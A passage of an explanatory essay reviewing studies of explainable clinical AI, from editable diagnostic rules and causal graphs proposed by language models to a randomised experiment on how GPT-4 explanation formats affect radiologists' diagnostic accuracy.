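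Cypko and colleagues suggest adding rules that strictly enforce the template, much like the validation loops that check a language model's answers. Clinicians would still have to check the medicine, because the rules would only block arrows between the wrong types of variable. A false arrow between the right types, such as one from a harmless condition to a cancerous lymph node, could still get through. Mixtral is an old model, and current ones would probably follow the template better.

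### Structure that a user can change

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) give a philosophical reason for wanting models that clinicians can edit. They argue that a system is explainable when it gives users a lasting structure they can inspect, modify and hold to account, and that fluent reasons are not enough.

Their example is an imaginary clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. A patient scores 1 point for an abnormal heart tracing, 1 for raised troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) and 0.5 for being over 65, and loses 1 if the pain has a clear cause outside the heart. A score of 2 or more means a same-day review. A nurse enters an abnormal tracing and an age over 65, and the score is 1.5. When the laboratory reports raised troponin, the nurse changes one field,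 the score becomes 2.5, and the nurse can tell the doctor exactly why.

The clinic later adds a chatbot, which recommends the same-day review and gives sensible reasons. When the doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin changed from raised to normal, the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. It may well give better advice than the score, but its next recommendation need not follow from the reasons it has just given. With the score, staff can work out in advance what a change will do.

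This is a good test of clinicians' understanding, but not of whether the system is right. The score, for example, counts troponin as zero while the result is pending, which treats an unknown result as normal. A Bayesian network would leave the result unknown and average over the possibilities. The score also doesn't model causes. Changing the troponin field shows how the recommendation would change, but lowering a patient's troponin would not heal the heart.

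Pafla and colleagues also caution that, although causal models are very powerful once people agree on the variables, in practice people may disagree about the variables themselves. The cardiologist in the worked example had to add a variable that nobody had thought of, which a network that lets users change only the numbers would not have allowed. A doctor on a ward also can't read a network of 1,000 variables, though anyone can check a score with four terms. Mascaro and colleagues accept that large networks need extra software to pick out what matters in a given case.

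### Rules that physicians can revise

Pafla and colleagues expect that language models could become explainable in this sense if developers gave them an editable layer. Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe such a layer in *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*. Their system uses a language model to turn a patient's notes into facts with weights between 0 and 1, then applies diagnostic rules to those facts.

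One worked example is a 58-year-old man whose chest has felt heavy for ten days, usually after he climbs stairs. He smokes, both his parents had heart attacks in their fifties, and his troponin is normal. The system scores stable angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries) at 0.72, pain from outside the heart at 0.18 and a heart attack at 0.10. A cardiologist who finds the pain atypical can lower the weight of "heaviness" with one click. The angina score then drops to 0.55, and the system recommends a treadmill test instead of an immediate angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries.

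Physicians can also add rules, exceptions or counterexamples. The system stores every version of the rules, so physicians can look up why a diagnosis changed between versions. Because these edits change the system's behaviour, they give physicians more control than the narratives in NEURON do.

The example leaves doubts about how the control works. The cardiologist's remark concerns one man's pain, but physicians can also change the weight in the shared rules, which would affect every later patient. A hospital would need to keep these two kinds of edit separate. The example also includes a strict version of the rules in Prolog, without weights, in which chest pain on exertion, a risk factor and no raised troponin are enough to conclude stable angina. The cardiologist's click would not change that conclusion. A language model also writes the final chain of reasoning from the rules and weights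 it receives, so the trace is less direct than MYCIN's.

The system also revises its own rules from past cases. For each disease and symptom it calculates

r = (cases with both + 1) / (cases with the symptom but not the disease + 1)

and adds the symptom to the disease's rule if r is high enough and there are enough cases. Suppose 40 patients with a clot in the lung had pain on breathing in, and 9 patients without a clot had it too. Then r is 41/10, or 4.1. This is a sensible way to find useful signs, but it is pure association, so it could bring in the same kind of misleading pattern as the asthma rule. A physician could remove such a pattern, but Fan and colleagues don't explain what happens if the next batch of cases puts it back.

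They tested the system on three collections of cases. On hospital records from MIMIC-IV, it ranked a correct diagnosis first in 57.2% of cases, against 53.3% for GPT-4o alone. On questions that patients had sent to an online clinic, GPT-4o alone did slightly better, at 49.9% against 47.0%. GPT-4o also rated the system's explanations between 3.2 and 3.7 out of 4, although it had extracted the symptoms they were based on. No physician revised a rule in these tests, so they don't show whether physicians' edits make the diagnoses better or worse.

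### Editing an explanation without changing the network

In both of these designs, an edit changes the model that produces the answer, but an edit can also change only the explanation. Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024), in *From explanation to intervention*, trained a neural network to detect pleural effusion on chest X-rays and then extracted rules from it. The network's last image-processing layer has 512 filters, each responding to some visual pattern. The extraction software treats a filter as "on" when its response is above that filter's average, and builds a small decision tree that imitates the network's answers.

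The first tree used five filters. Two responded mainly to the upper middle of the chest and the outline of the heart, two to the right collarbone, and one to no particular part of the body. An experienced medical professional could not connect the last three with pleural effusion. The tool lets a user swap filters and see the effect, so these three were replaced with filters that responded to the left and right hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs.

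| | Effusions detected | Healthy X-rays recognised | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 95.0% | 97.5% | – |
| Extracted rules | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Rules after the expert's changes | 93.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| The same with a different filter for the heart | 92.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |

The expert's changes made the rules more plausible to a doctor and left their accuracy about the same, but the rules now agree slightly less with the network, so they are a less faithful explanation of it. The percentages appear to come from the 400 training images, since 93.0% of the 40 effusions set aside for validation would not be a whole number of patients. Accuracy on new patients could be lower.

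The network did not change, so a hospital that kept using it would get the same answers with a more reassuring explanation. Deleting an unexplained filter from the rules does not stop the network from relying on it. When Ngan and colleagues switched off every filter they could link to a part of the body, leaving the 81% of filters that nobody could interpret, the network was still 93.0% accurate, compared with 96.2% when complete.

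The edit would have a real effect if the hospital used the rules in place of the network, or switched off the unexplained filters in the network. With only the interpretable filters left on, accuracy was 94.3%, a fairly small loss. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues present the project as a full cycle in which the extracted knowledge is used to fine-tune the network, but Ngan and colleagues report no retraining after the expert's changes.

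It is also unclear how much one person's approval is worth. Several sets of rules did about equally well, so accuracy could not show which set was the right explanation. Ngan and colleagues write that an effusion typically shows in the lower part of the lungs, yet three of the four regions in the approved rules lie higher up, which another radiologist might have questioned. The rules also only link image patterns to a diagnosis, so an expert who corrects them corrects associations, not causes.

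### Ten clinicians in Pavia

Clinicians can edit a model only if they can read its structure, and a small experiment at a hospital in Pavia gives some reason to doubt that they can. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked five specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine to look at real COVID-19 cases. For each case, software predicted whether the patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. One prediction came from a Bayesian network, which served as its own explanation. Another came from a less readable model, with two post hoc explanations, a SHAP chart and a small decision tree made for that patient.

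Each clinician saw ten patients and rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped with the decision. SHAP scored highest on both, and the Bayesian network scored lowest. The infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the best explanation in 72% of cases. The emergency doctors were more divided, choosing SHAP in 44% of cases and the tree in 36%. One said the tree resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors carry in their heads. Two clinicians who thought aloud while they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and 20 to 30 seconds on the network, which they often skipped.

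This is a poor result for Bayesian networks, but it is weaker evidence about the ones that clinicians build. The Pavia network was an existing classifier, developed in earlier work to make these predictions, and the clinicians who rated it could not change it. Their training was a recorded video, which Bergomi and colleagues suggest may have been too short. Unlike INSITE, the network also did not show which finding mattered most. A cardiologist who had drawn the arrows would probably find the graph easier to read, but most doctors who use a network will not have helped to build it.

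The clinicians' preferences may not be a good guide. They agreed with 86% of the predictions, even though the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. They therefore accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions. This looks like over-reliance, and more experienced clinicians tended to agree more often. However, a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of those patients were probably borderline, so the clinicians may sometimes have had good reason to agree with the software.

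The experiment also cannot show which explanation misled the clinicians, because they decided only after seeing all three, and nobody recorded what they would have decided without any. Two clinicians rated each patient's explanations, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on any of the three methods. Bergomi and colleagues recommend that future studies record clinicians' decisions before and after they see each explanation.

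## Causal models learned from data or proposed by a language model

Few hospitals could arrange the 126 hours of expert meetings behind the COVID-19 networks for every disease they treat, so developers have looked for sources of causal links that take less expert time. The "is-a" links that NEURON takes from an ontology aren't causal. Patient records and language models look more promising. Software can search records for signs of cause and effect, and a language model can suggest causal links from what it learned in training.

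### Three graphs that fit the same records

Suppose a clinic asks 1,000 people whether they are stressed, sleep badly and get headaches, with these invented results.

| Group | People | Poor sleep | Headaches | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed | 400 | 300 | 200 | 150 |
| Not stressed | 600 | 120 | 60 | 12 |

Poor sleepers get more headaches than good sleepers, 39% against 17%. Among stressed people, though, half of the poor sleepers and half of the good sleepers get headaches, and among the others it is 10% of both. Once the clinic knows whether somebody is stressed, asking about sleep gives no further information about headaches. Three graphs predict exactly this pattern:

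- Sleep first: poor sleep → stress → headaches
- Stress first: poor sleep ← stress → headaches
- Headaches first: poor sleep ← stress ← headaches

Each graph reproduces the table exactly. In the sleep-first graph, 420 of 1,000 people sleep badly, 300 of those are stressed, and half of stressed people get headaches, so 150 people have all three. In the stress-first graph, 400 people are stressed, 75% of them sleep badly, and half of stressed people get headaches, which also gives 150. A larger survey, even of a million people, would not distinguish the graphs.

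The three graphs do differ in what they predict about treatment. The sleep-first graph predicts that curing everybody's insomnia would reduce the share of people with headaches from 26% to 17%. The other two predict no change.

Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026), in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, call such a set of graphs an equivalence class. They also describe the collider, a pattern in which two causes share an effect and which data can reveal. If poor sleep and headaches each caused stress and had no other connection, they would be unrelated in the whole group but related among stressed people. The PC algorithm, a standard program, removes the link between any two variables that are independent once it takes some of the others into account, then looks for colliders and points their arrows at the shared effect. Other links may stay without a direction. Score-based programs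 instead search for the graph that best fits the data after a penalty for complexity, and they give the three sleep graphs the same score.

More variables make the search much harder. Six variables allow over three million graphs, according to *Computer-Aided Experiment Planning toward Causal Discovery in Neuroscience*. Most programs also assume that the data include every common cause, which hospital records rarely do. The pneumonia data, for instance, did not show who received intensive care. *Learning interpretable causal networks from very large datasets*, which analyses the records of 400,000 breast cancer patients, reports that methods like PC are sound with unlimited data but unreliable on the fairly small datasets they can handle in practice. Experiments narrow the choice of graphs, as Squires and Uhler (2022) explain in *Causal Structure Learning*. Treating insomnia in a random half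 of the clinic's patients would show whether the sleep-first graph was right.

Software that learns causal graphs from data can get even obvious arrows wrong. In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025) learned a graph from 400 rows of data on sleep and lifestyle. The graph showed occupation influencing age and gender, and both links were highly statistically significant, even though a new job can't change a person's age. The researchers then asked GPT-4o and Claude for arrows, and the models proposed that sleep and stress influence each other. That is sensible, but a Bayesian network can't contain loops, so the researchers had to pick one direction themselves.

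### A COVID-19 network rewritten for a language model

One way to settle the direction of a causal arrow is to find out which variable came first. Alemi, Lybarger and colleagues (2025) did this for COVID-19 in *Causal networks guiding large language models*. They surveyed 822 patients about 17 symptoms, age and gender, and worked out the usual order of the symptoms. They then ran a series of LASSO regressions, which drop weak predictors. One predicted the patient's PCR test result, and the others predicted later symptoms from earlier ones.

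Twelve of the 19 variables, such as fever, cough and loss of smell, predicted the test result directly. The other seven, such as sweating and a runny nose, were useful only when one of those twelve was missing. For example, if a patient has not mentioned loss of smell, the network can estimate how likely it is from the patient's gender and whether they are sweating.

The arrows in Alemi and colleagues' network run from symptoms to diagnosis, although biologically the infection causes the fever. Time order can't correct this because people notice symptoms before they get a test result. The reversal does no harm in prediction, which is what they use the network for, and the same is true of the reversed arrow from swollen ankles to heart failure.

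They wanted patients to be able to use the network in conversation at home, so they turned it into training examples for a language model. Each example paired a description of a patient with the network's answer. Each of the 19 variables could be present, absent or unknown, so covering every case would take 3¹⁹ combinations, or about 1.16 billion. But indirect variables stop mattering once the direct ones are known. In a small example with gender, sweating and loss of smell, this cut 27 combinations to 11. For the whole network, the team put the number at 3¹², or 531,441.

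One description is of a patient aged 18 to 30, more than three days into the illness, with chest pain and no appetite, taste or smell. The matching answer is that COVID-19 is "probable" and that 64 out of 100 people in a similar situation had it. The 64 is an estimate from the regressions, not a count, because there were only 822 patients for half a million combinations and most combinations had none.

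The team tested the network and the language model on the survey with cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest). It also tested both on 80 university staff who described their illness in their own words. The scores are AUCs.

| | 822 surveyed patients | 80 free descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal network | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the network | 0.88 | 0.76 |
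| Missing answers | 13% | 82% |

The language model was slightly less accurate than the network, which is unsurprising because it was trained to copy the network. Alemi and colleagues don't say which language model they used, so it is hard to guess whether a newer one would have lost less accuracy. The 0.01 difference on the free descriptions is too small to interpret with 80 people.

The drop from the survey to the free descriptions is more informative. People who write freely mention only the symptoms they have, and 99% of them did not say whether they had diarrhoea or difficulty breathing. The network's method for filling these gaps failed because the indirect variables it relied on were missing too.

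After training, the language model answers from its weights and no longer uses the network, so, like the toxicity predictor, it doesn't count as a neuro-symbolic system. Alemi and colleagues also propose a better arrangement: running the network during the conversation to determine what to ask next. If the patient hasn't mentioned fever, the software asks about it, and if the patient can't say, it asks about the symptoms that predict fever. It could also tell the patient that it has assumed there is no fever. That would be a faithful and useful explanation, but the team has not tested it.

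### A language model that proposes the graph

A language model can also propose the arrows in a causal graph. The main reason for caution, given in *Causal Parrots* (2023), is that language models repeat causal facts from text and cannot work out causes from measurements. The paper still recommends them as a starting point. Kristian Kersting, one of its authors, helped develop CLARA, which follows that advice. In *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026), Komarasamy, Mathur and colleagues applied CLARA to the records of 3,856 first-time mothers. Their graph has nine risk factors, such as age, smoking and family history, and four outcomes: preeclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure), new hypertension, gestational diabetes and preterm birth.

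1. The language model receives the variables and a list of arrows that experts forbid because they run backwards in time. It proposes seven graphs, each of which merges five separate answers.
2. Software scores each graph against the records by how probable the graph makes them, minus a penalty for every probability that the graph needs. With 3,856 records, an extra probability has to make the records about 62 times as likely to be worth adding.
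3. The seven best graphs go back to the language model as examples, and it proposes another. This happens five times.
4. The software merges the seven best graphs into one.

Like any other score based on fit, the score in step 2 can help decide which variables to link, but it cannot determine the direction of many links. Those directions have to come from the language model or the list of forbidden arrows.

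### Counting wrong predictions about interventions

Komarasamy and colleagues judge a graph mainly by its structural intervention distance, which Peters and Bühlmann (2013) introduced in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*. It counts the ordered pairs of variables (x, y) for which the proposed graph's formula for the effect of intervening on x, P(y|do(x)), can give a wrong answer. The formula is the one that gave the death rate for a hospital without intensive care, with the direct causes of x in place of asthma. For p variables, the distance runs from 0 to p(p − 1).

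Three variables make six ordered pairs. If the sleep-first graph is true, the stress-first graph gets three of them wrong: the effects of sleep on stress, of sleep on headaches and of stress on sleep. The headaches-first graph gets all six wrong, although it fits the records just as well. A simpler measure counts the arrows that are missing, extra or reversed. By that measure, the stress-first graph has only one mistake.

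Adding a needless arrow from poor sleep directly to headaches in the sleep-first graph also counts as one mistake by the simpler measure. But the intervention distance is 0, because with enough records the extra arrow would turn out to carry no effect. Peters and Bühlmann prove that the distance is 0 exactly when the proposed graph contains every true arrow, however many others it contains. They add that real data are limited, so extra arrows can still make the estimates worse.

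Komarasamy and colleagues compared CLARA's graph with one drawn by their obstetrics expert. They also tested CLARA on noisy artificial data from ALARM, the network of 37 variables that INSITE explained to anaesthetists. The hybrid in the table starts from the language model's graph and changes one arrow at a time to improve the fit.

| Method | Pregnancy: wrong interventions (of 156) | Pregnancy: wrong arrows | ALARM: wrong interventions (of 1,332) | ALARM: wrong arrows |
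|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC, from data only | 83 | 34 | 314 | 35 |
| FCI, from data only | 79 | 32 | 368 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 8.8 | 29.2 | 205.7 | 48.2 |
| Hybrid with GPT-5.2 | 21.0 | 27.4 | 194.2 | 41.6 |
| CLARA with GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 28.4 | 139.8 | 66.0 |

On the pregnancy records, two programs that used only data did very badly, with PC finding about a tenth of the expert's arrows and FCI almost none. Giving them the list of forbidden arrows made no difference. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, found nearly all of the expert's arrows at the first attempt. The hybrid did worse than GPT-5.2 because it deleted true arrows with weak effects. With Llama 3.3, from 2024, CLARA made 31.4 wrong predictions, compared with 47.4 for a single attempt, so the choice of language model mattered more than the search.

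CLARA's score of 0 is less impressive than it looks, because a graph that linked every pair of variables in the right order would also score 0. The 13 variables make 78 pairs, of which the CLARA graph that the team examined links 61 and the expert's graph links 31. Two of the team's other results suggest that much of the gain comes from adding arrows. On ALARM, merging more graphs lowered the distance, whereas running more rounds hardly changed it. Scrambling 60% of the data instead of 20% also made little difference. Komarasamy and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the data contribute little.

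They defend the extra arrows by arguing that in medicine it is worse to miss a cause than to assume one. That is reasonable when software uses the graph to calculate a treatment's effect, but much less so when a doctor reads the graph as an explanation, because every false arrow is then a false statement about the patient.

The 30 extra arrows may not be false, though, because reference graphs reflect experts' choices, as *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) points out. Clinicians also draw different graphs from the same material. In *InsightFlow* (Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues, 2026), causal graphs that pairs of clinicians drew from the same therapy sessions scored 0.45 for similarity, where 1 means the same structure. Graphs by Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 0.38 and 0.43 against the clinicians' graphs.

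CLARA's clinical expert rated 26 of the 30 extra arrows as established and the other four as plausible. Yet Komarasamy and colleagues say that the original graph contained every causal relation known to their clinicians. Perhaps people forget arrows that they would recognise if shown them, in which case a language model can usefully remind them. Or perhaps people readily agree with a plausible arrow, particularly when it comes with a supporting statistic, as these did. Including some arrows known to be false would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

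Some of the approved arrows are also doubtful as direct causes. The team says several of them stand in for variables missing from the data. But it partly attributes the arrow from body mass index to preterm birth to gestational diabetes and preeclampsia, which are both in the graph.

GPT-5.2 may have seen ALARM during training, because the network has been public since 1989. An audit in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) included ALARM but could not settle whether language models had memorised such networks. GPT-5.2 clearly did not reproduce ALARM from memory, since only about 40% of the arrows in its first attempt were correct.

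### How well language models know causes

The most direct test of whether a language model can reject a false cause used only 17 hypotheses. Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, took them from an analysis of repeated emergency visits by people with diabetes. One was that poor circulation in the leg veins causes foot ulcers. Four clinicians had judged 11 of the 17 to be true. The team gave all 17 to eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

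The eight models' accuracy ranged from 53% to 82%. Accepting every hypothesis would have scored 65%, and five of the models got only one more answer right than that. Most models accepted all 11 true hypotheses, but none rejected more than three of the six false ones. The instructions may have encouraged acceptance, because they told the model to imagine being a researcher trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis.

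The models had to cite up to three scientific papers for each yes answer. Gemini Pro did best, and 28 of the 48 papers it cited existed. None of Mistral's 46 did. A doctor who doubts an arrow in a causal graph can't check it against invented references. Newer models that search the literature should invent far fewer references, but a real paper can still report only an association, not a causal effect.

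Giving language models access to papers doesn't always improve the causal arrows they propose. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to reproduce two expert causal graphs about children with cerebral palsy, one on the energy they use in walking and the other on how surgery changes their gait. The team collected more than 2,500 papers and removed the two that contained the answers.

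| F1 against the expert graph | Energy use | Gait |
|---|---|---|
| PC, from data only | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the best search method for each graph | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Searching the papers helped a lot with energy use but made the gait graph slightly worse. Papers often describe indirect effects or associations, which a language model can mistake for direct causes.

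*Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues, 2025) uses 33 questions about common blood tests, written by the team, for each of Pearl's three levels. Four medically trained raters marked the answers of GPT-o1 and a small Llama 3.2, both from 2024. One set of questions was about a 61-year-old woman who smokes and has an HbA1c of 8.2, a sign of poorly controlled blood sugar. An intervention question was what would happen to her HbA1c in seven months if she quit, and a counterfactual question was whether it would still be 8.2 if she had never smoked.

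| AUC | GPT-o1 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Intervention | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| All questions | 0.80 | 0.73 |

It would be surprising if GPT-o1 really found counterfactuals easier than associations. The raters judged most answers correct, including 60 of the 66 on interventions, so these scores depend on a few mistakes. GPT-o1's specificity is also 0.93 in the paper's abstract but 0.70 in its results. It takes only general knowledge about smoking to say that a woman's blood sugar would probably be lower if she had never smoked. No one can observe what would have happened to her, so the raters could judge only whether the answer was plausible.

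A causal model also needs numbers, which clinicians find hard to supply and language models do not yet estimate well. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gave four language models the correct arrows of seven published networks and had them estimate each arrow's strength. Only one network, on muscle wasting, was plainly medical. The language models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from 2024, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025 and GPT-5.4 from 2026.

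Over 25 runs on each network, the three larger models' answers varied even at a setting meant to remove randomness. The smallest model was consistent but less accurate. Changing the units in the muscle-wasting network sometimes improved the estimates, although the biology was the same. Adding a false arrow to a network about household spending usually made the estimates worse, but GPT-5.4's came closer to the true strengths. The team switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning to use the low-randomness setting, so the test probably understates what the model can do. Yamaoka and colleagues advise against using language models to estimate causal effects for real clinical decisions.

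### Compared with models that clinicians build

A clinician can add a causal arrow that appears in no record or textbook, such as the one from asthma to intensive care in a particular group of hospitals. Software that learns from records can't do this, and a language model can do it only if somebody wrote the reason down. Hospital notes contain some of these reasons. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models* (Vossler, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read patients' notes and estimate how much time a new hospital policy would save. Moving a consultation from Monday to the Friday before, for example, saves no time if the patient's nursing home doesn't admit people at weekends. The method uses expert judgement only for what the data can't show, mainly the direct effect of an untried policy, and statistics for the rest. For 11 proposed policies, the language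 model's estimates closely matched those of human experts.

The automatic methods take far less work to run. One run of CLARA needs about 60 answers from a language model, while the COVID-19 networks took meetings to build. Clinicians still have to check the result, and a method that proposes twice as many arrows gives them more to check. The automatic methods therefore save the most work when nobody checks the result carefully, which is also when they are most dangerous.

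Updating these graphs simply means running the software again on new records or with a newer language model. The new graph may contain a reversed arrow even though medical knowledge hasn't changed, because several graphs fit the records equally well and language models vary from run to run. A doctor who had learned to read the old graph would then have to start again. A network that clinicians maintain usually changes in only a few places, though someone has to organise the meeting and rerun the old cases. Alemi and colleagues' language model takes the most work to update, because changing one regression means rewriting up to half a million examples and retraining the model.

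If a system stores its causal model as a graph, clinicians can correct it, however it was produced. A cardiologist could delete an arrow from CLARA's graph as easily as from one drawn by a colleague. It is harder to know that the arrow is wrong, and clinicians who argued over it are better placed to know this than clinicians who approved it from a list. In the sleep study, a second language model checked the first one's arrows and confirmed 10 of 12. This is a weak safeguard, because models trained on much the same text are likely to make the same mistakes. A clinician who spots an error in Alemi and colleagues' language model can't correct it without the developers.

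The source of an arrow also limits what an explanation may claim. A network learned from records can support the claim that patients with these symptoms often tested positive. A graph proposed by a language model can support the claim that the medical literature links two conditions, provided that someone has checked the references. A model built by clinicians can support a stronger claim, that named specialists believe one thing causes another, and give their reasons. The specialists may still be wrong, and only a trial or a careful study of treated and untreated patients can show that acting on the cause will help. CLARA's graph includes an arrow from race to smoking, but the studies behind it concern social and economic circumstances, which are not in the graph. A hospital that printed the arrow in an explanation would be telling doctors something that those studies do not support.

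## Radiologists given three forms of language-model explanation

Suermondt and Cooper's pilot in anaesthesia did not settle whether explaining a wrong answer would help a doctor reject it or give the doctor false confidence in it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment that bears on this question, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave radiologists advice from GPT-4 in three formats, without removing its mistakes. GPT-4 had no rules or graph attached, so the results also suggest how much a language model's explanations can do without a symbolic component.

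### The experiment

The 101 participants were radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. In late 2025, each diagnosed the same 20 cases online. Each case came from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and had about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI images. The journal's quiz is multiple-choice, but these radiologists had to type a diagnosis, and only a complete one counted, so "metabolic toxicity" scored zero for a patient with manganese poisoning.

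The researchers assigned the radiologists to four groups at random. A control group of 24 had no help from a language model, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats:

- A short answer (24 radiologists) gave one diagnosis in about 63 words, with little or no reasoning.
- A ranked list (30 radiologists) gave five diagnoses, from most to least likely, with a brief justification for each. It averaged 209 words.
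- A chain-of-thought (23 radiologists) gave one diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation, in about 189 words.

Spitzer and colleagues print all three outputs for a 59-year-old woman with pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver and abnormal areas in the spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye's pigmented layer. The chain-of-thought output named metastatic ocular melanoma and gave six reasons. The ranked list of five diagnoses put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not include melanoma. The short answer suggested a cancer that had spread from the eye, possibly a melanoma. Because the short answer also gave reasons, the experiment compares a brief explanation with a long one as much as it compares an explanation with none.

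### The effect on accuracy

The paper's abstract gives the gain from the chain-of-thought explanation as 12.2%, but the results section shows that this means percentage points. If radiologists without help got 60% of cases right (an invented figure), a 12.2% rise would take them to about 67%, and a 12.2-point rise to about 72%. The interval in the table is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

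| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer against no help | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Ranked list against no help | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Chain-of-thought against no help | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Chain-of-thought against short answer | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |
| Chain-of-thought against ranked list | +9.7 | 3.2 to 16.3 |

Only the chain-of-thought explanation clearly improved on working without help. Its advantage over the short answer is much less certain, because the lower end of the interval is just above zero.

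Some of that lead comes from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to explain itself step by step also changed its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with the chain-of-thought and 15 with the short answer, and the first entry in its ranked list was right in 13. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so the one extra correct answer could have raised their average by at most about 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

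Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. In a regression that held the correctness of GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation constant, the odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain-of-thought as with the short answer. They also analysed separately the cases where GPT-4's output was equally right or equally wrong in every format. Judging by the percentages, these were probably eight of the 20 cases. On these, the chain-of-thought group scored 94.0%, the ranked-list group 95.8%, the short-answer group 89.6% and the control group 77.6%, and the chain-of-thought had no significant advantage. These cases were easier than average and left less room for improvement, so this analysis makes the main result less secure but doesn't refute it.

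The chain-of-thought explanations may also have done better because they were longer. When the team adjusted for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts, the chain-of-thought's lead over no help fell from 12.2 points to 4.6, and its lead over the short answer fell to 2.5. But the format largely determined the length, so a statistical adjustment can't separate their effects well. A better test would include a group that reads a long explanation without steps.

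(One more check, which adjusts for the radiologists' experience and skills, is confusing because the text gives the same figure, 7.0 points, for two different comparisons. The numbers make sense if each is a group's lead over the control group: 15.1 points for the chain-of-thought, 7.0 for the short answer and 3.9 for the ranked list.)

### When the model was wrong

The next table shows how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the ranked list, GPT-4's diagnosis is the first entry. The team judged GPT-4's explanation separately from its diagnosis, since a model can reach the right diagnosis for bad reasons.

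| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Short answer | Ranked list | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to spot and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only when chain-of-thought is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who read a chain-of-thought gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 about as often as those who read a short answer. In this experiment, the answer to Suermondt and Cooper's question is therefore that the reasoning neither helped doctors reject a wrong conclusion nor made them more likely to accept it. The evidence is thin, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four chain-of-thought cases and five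 short-answer cases. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistake without any advice, so giving the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 isn't always over-reliance.

The gap between the chain-of-thought and the short answer was largest where GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its explanation was flawed. Radiologists who read a chain-of-thought followed the advice slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%), the opposite of what we would expect if they were checking the reasoning. They may have recognised the diagnosis as correct and ignored the flaws, or a long explanation may have persuaded them whether or not it was sound.

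The ranked list did the most harm. In the seven cases where its first entry was wrong, most radiologists chose that entry anyway, although the right diagnosis was second on the list in three of them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses. The case of the woman with melanoma shows how that could happen. They also blame a lack of reasoning in the lists, but this is less convincing because the list in their own example gives a reason for every entry.

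### Harder cases and more experienced radiologists

The chain-of-thought group tended to outperform the control and ranked-list groups among radiologists with more and less than 12 years in radiology, and among those with basic and advanced computer skills. The pattern was similar for easier and harder cases. The researchers defined the harder half as the ten cases on which the control group did worst. The control group probably did badly on some of these by chance, which exaggerates the benefit of help on hard cases.

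Specialists who diagnosed cases in their own field gained 13.0 points over the control group with the chain-of-thought, 7.9 with the short answer and 3.7 with the ranked list. These gains are close to the overall ones, so specialist knowledge doesn't seem to have made the chain-of-thought redundant. Among the 57 general radiologists, the chain-of-thought's lead over the short answer just missed statistical significance (p = 0.0504), even on the more lenient one-sided test. With about 14 general radiologists per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

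### What the accuracy scores leave out

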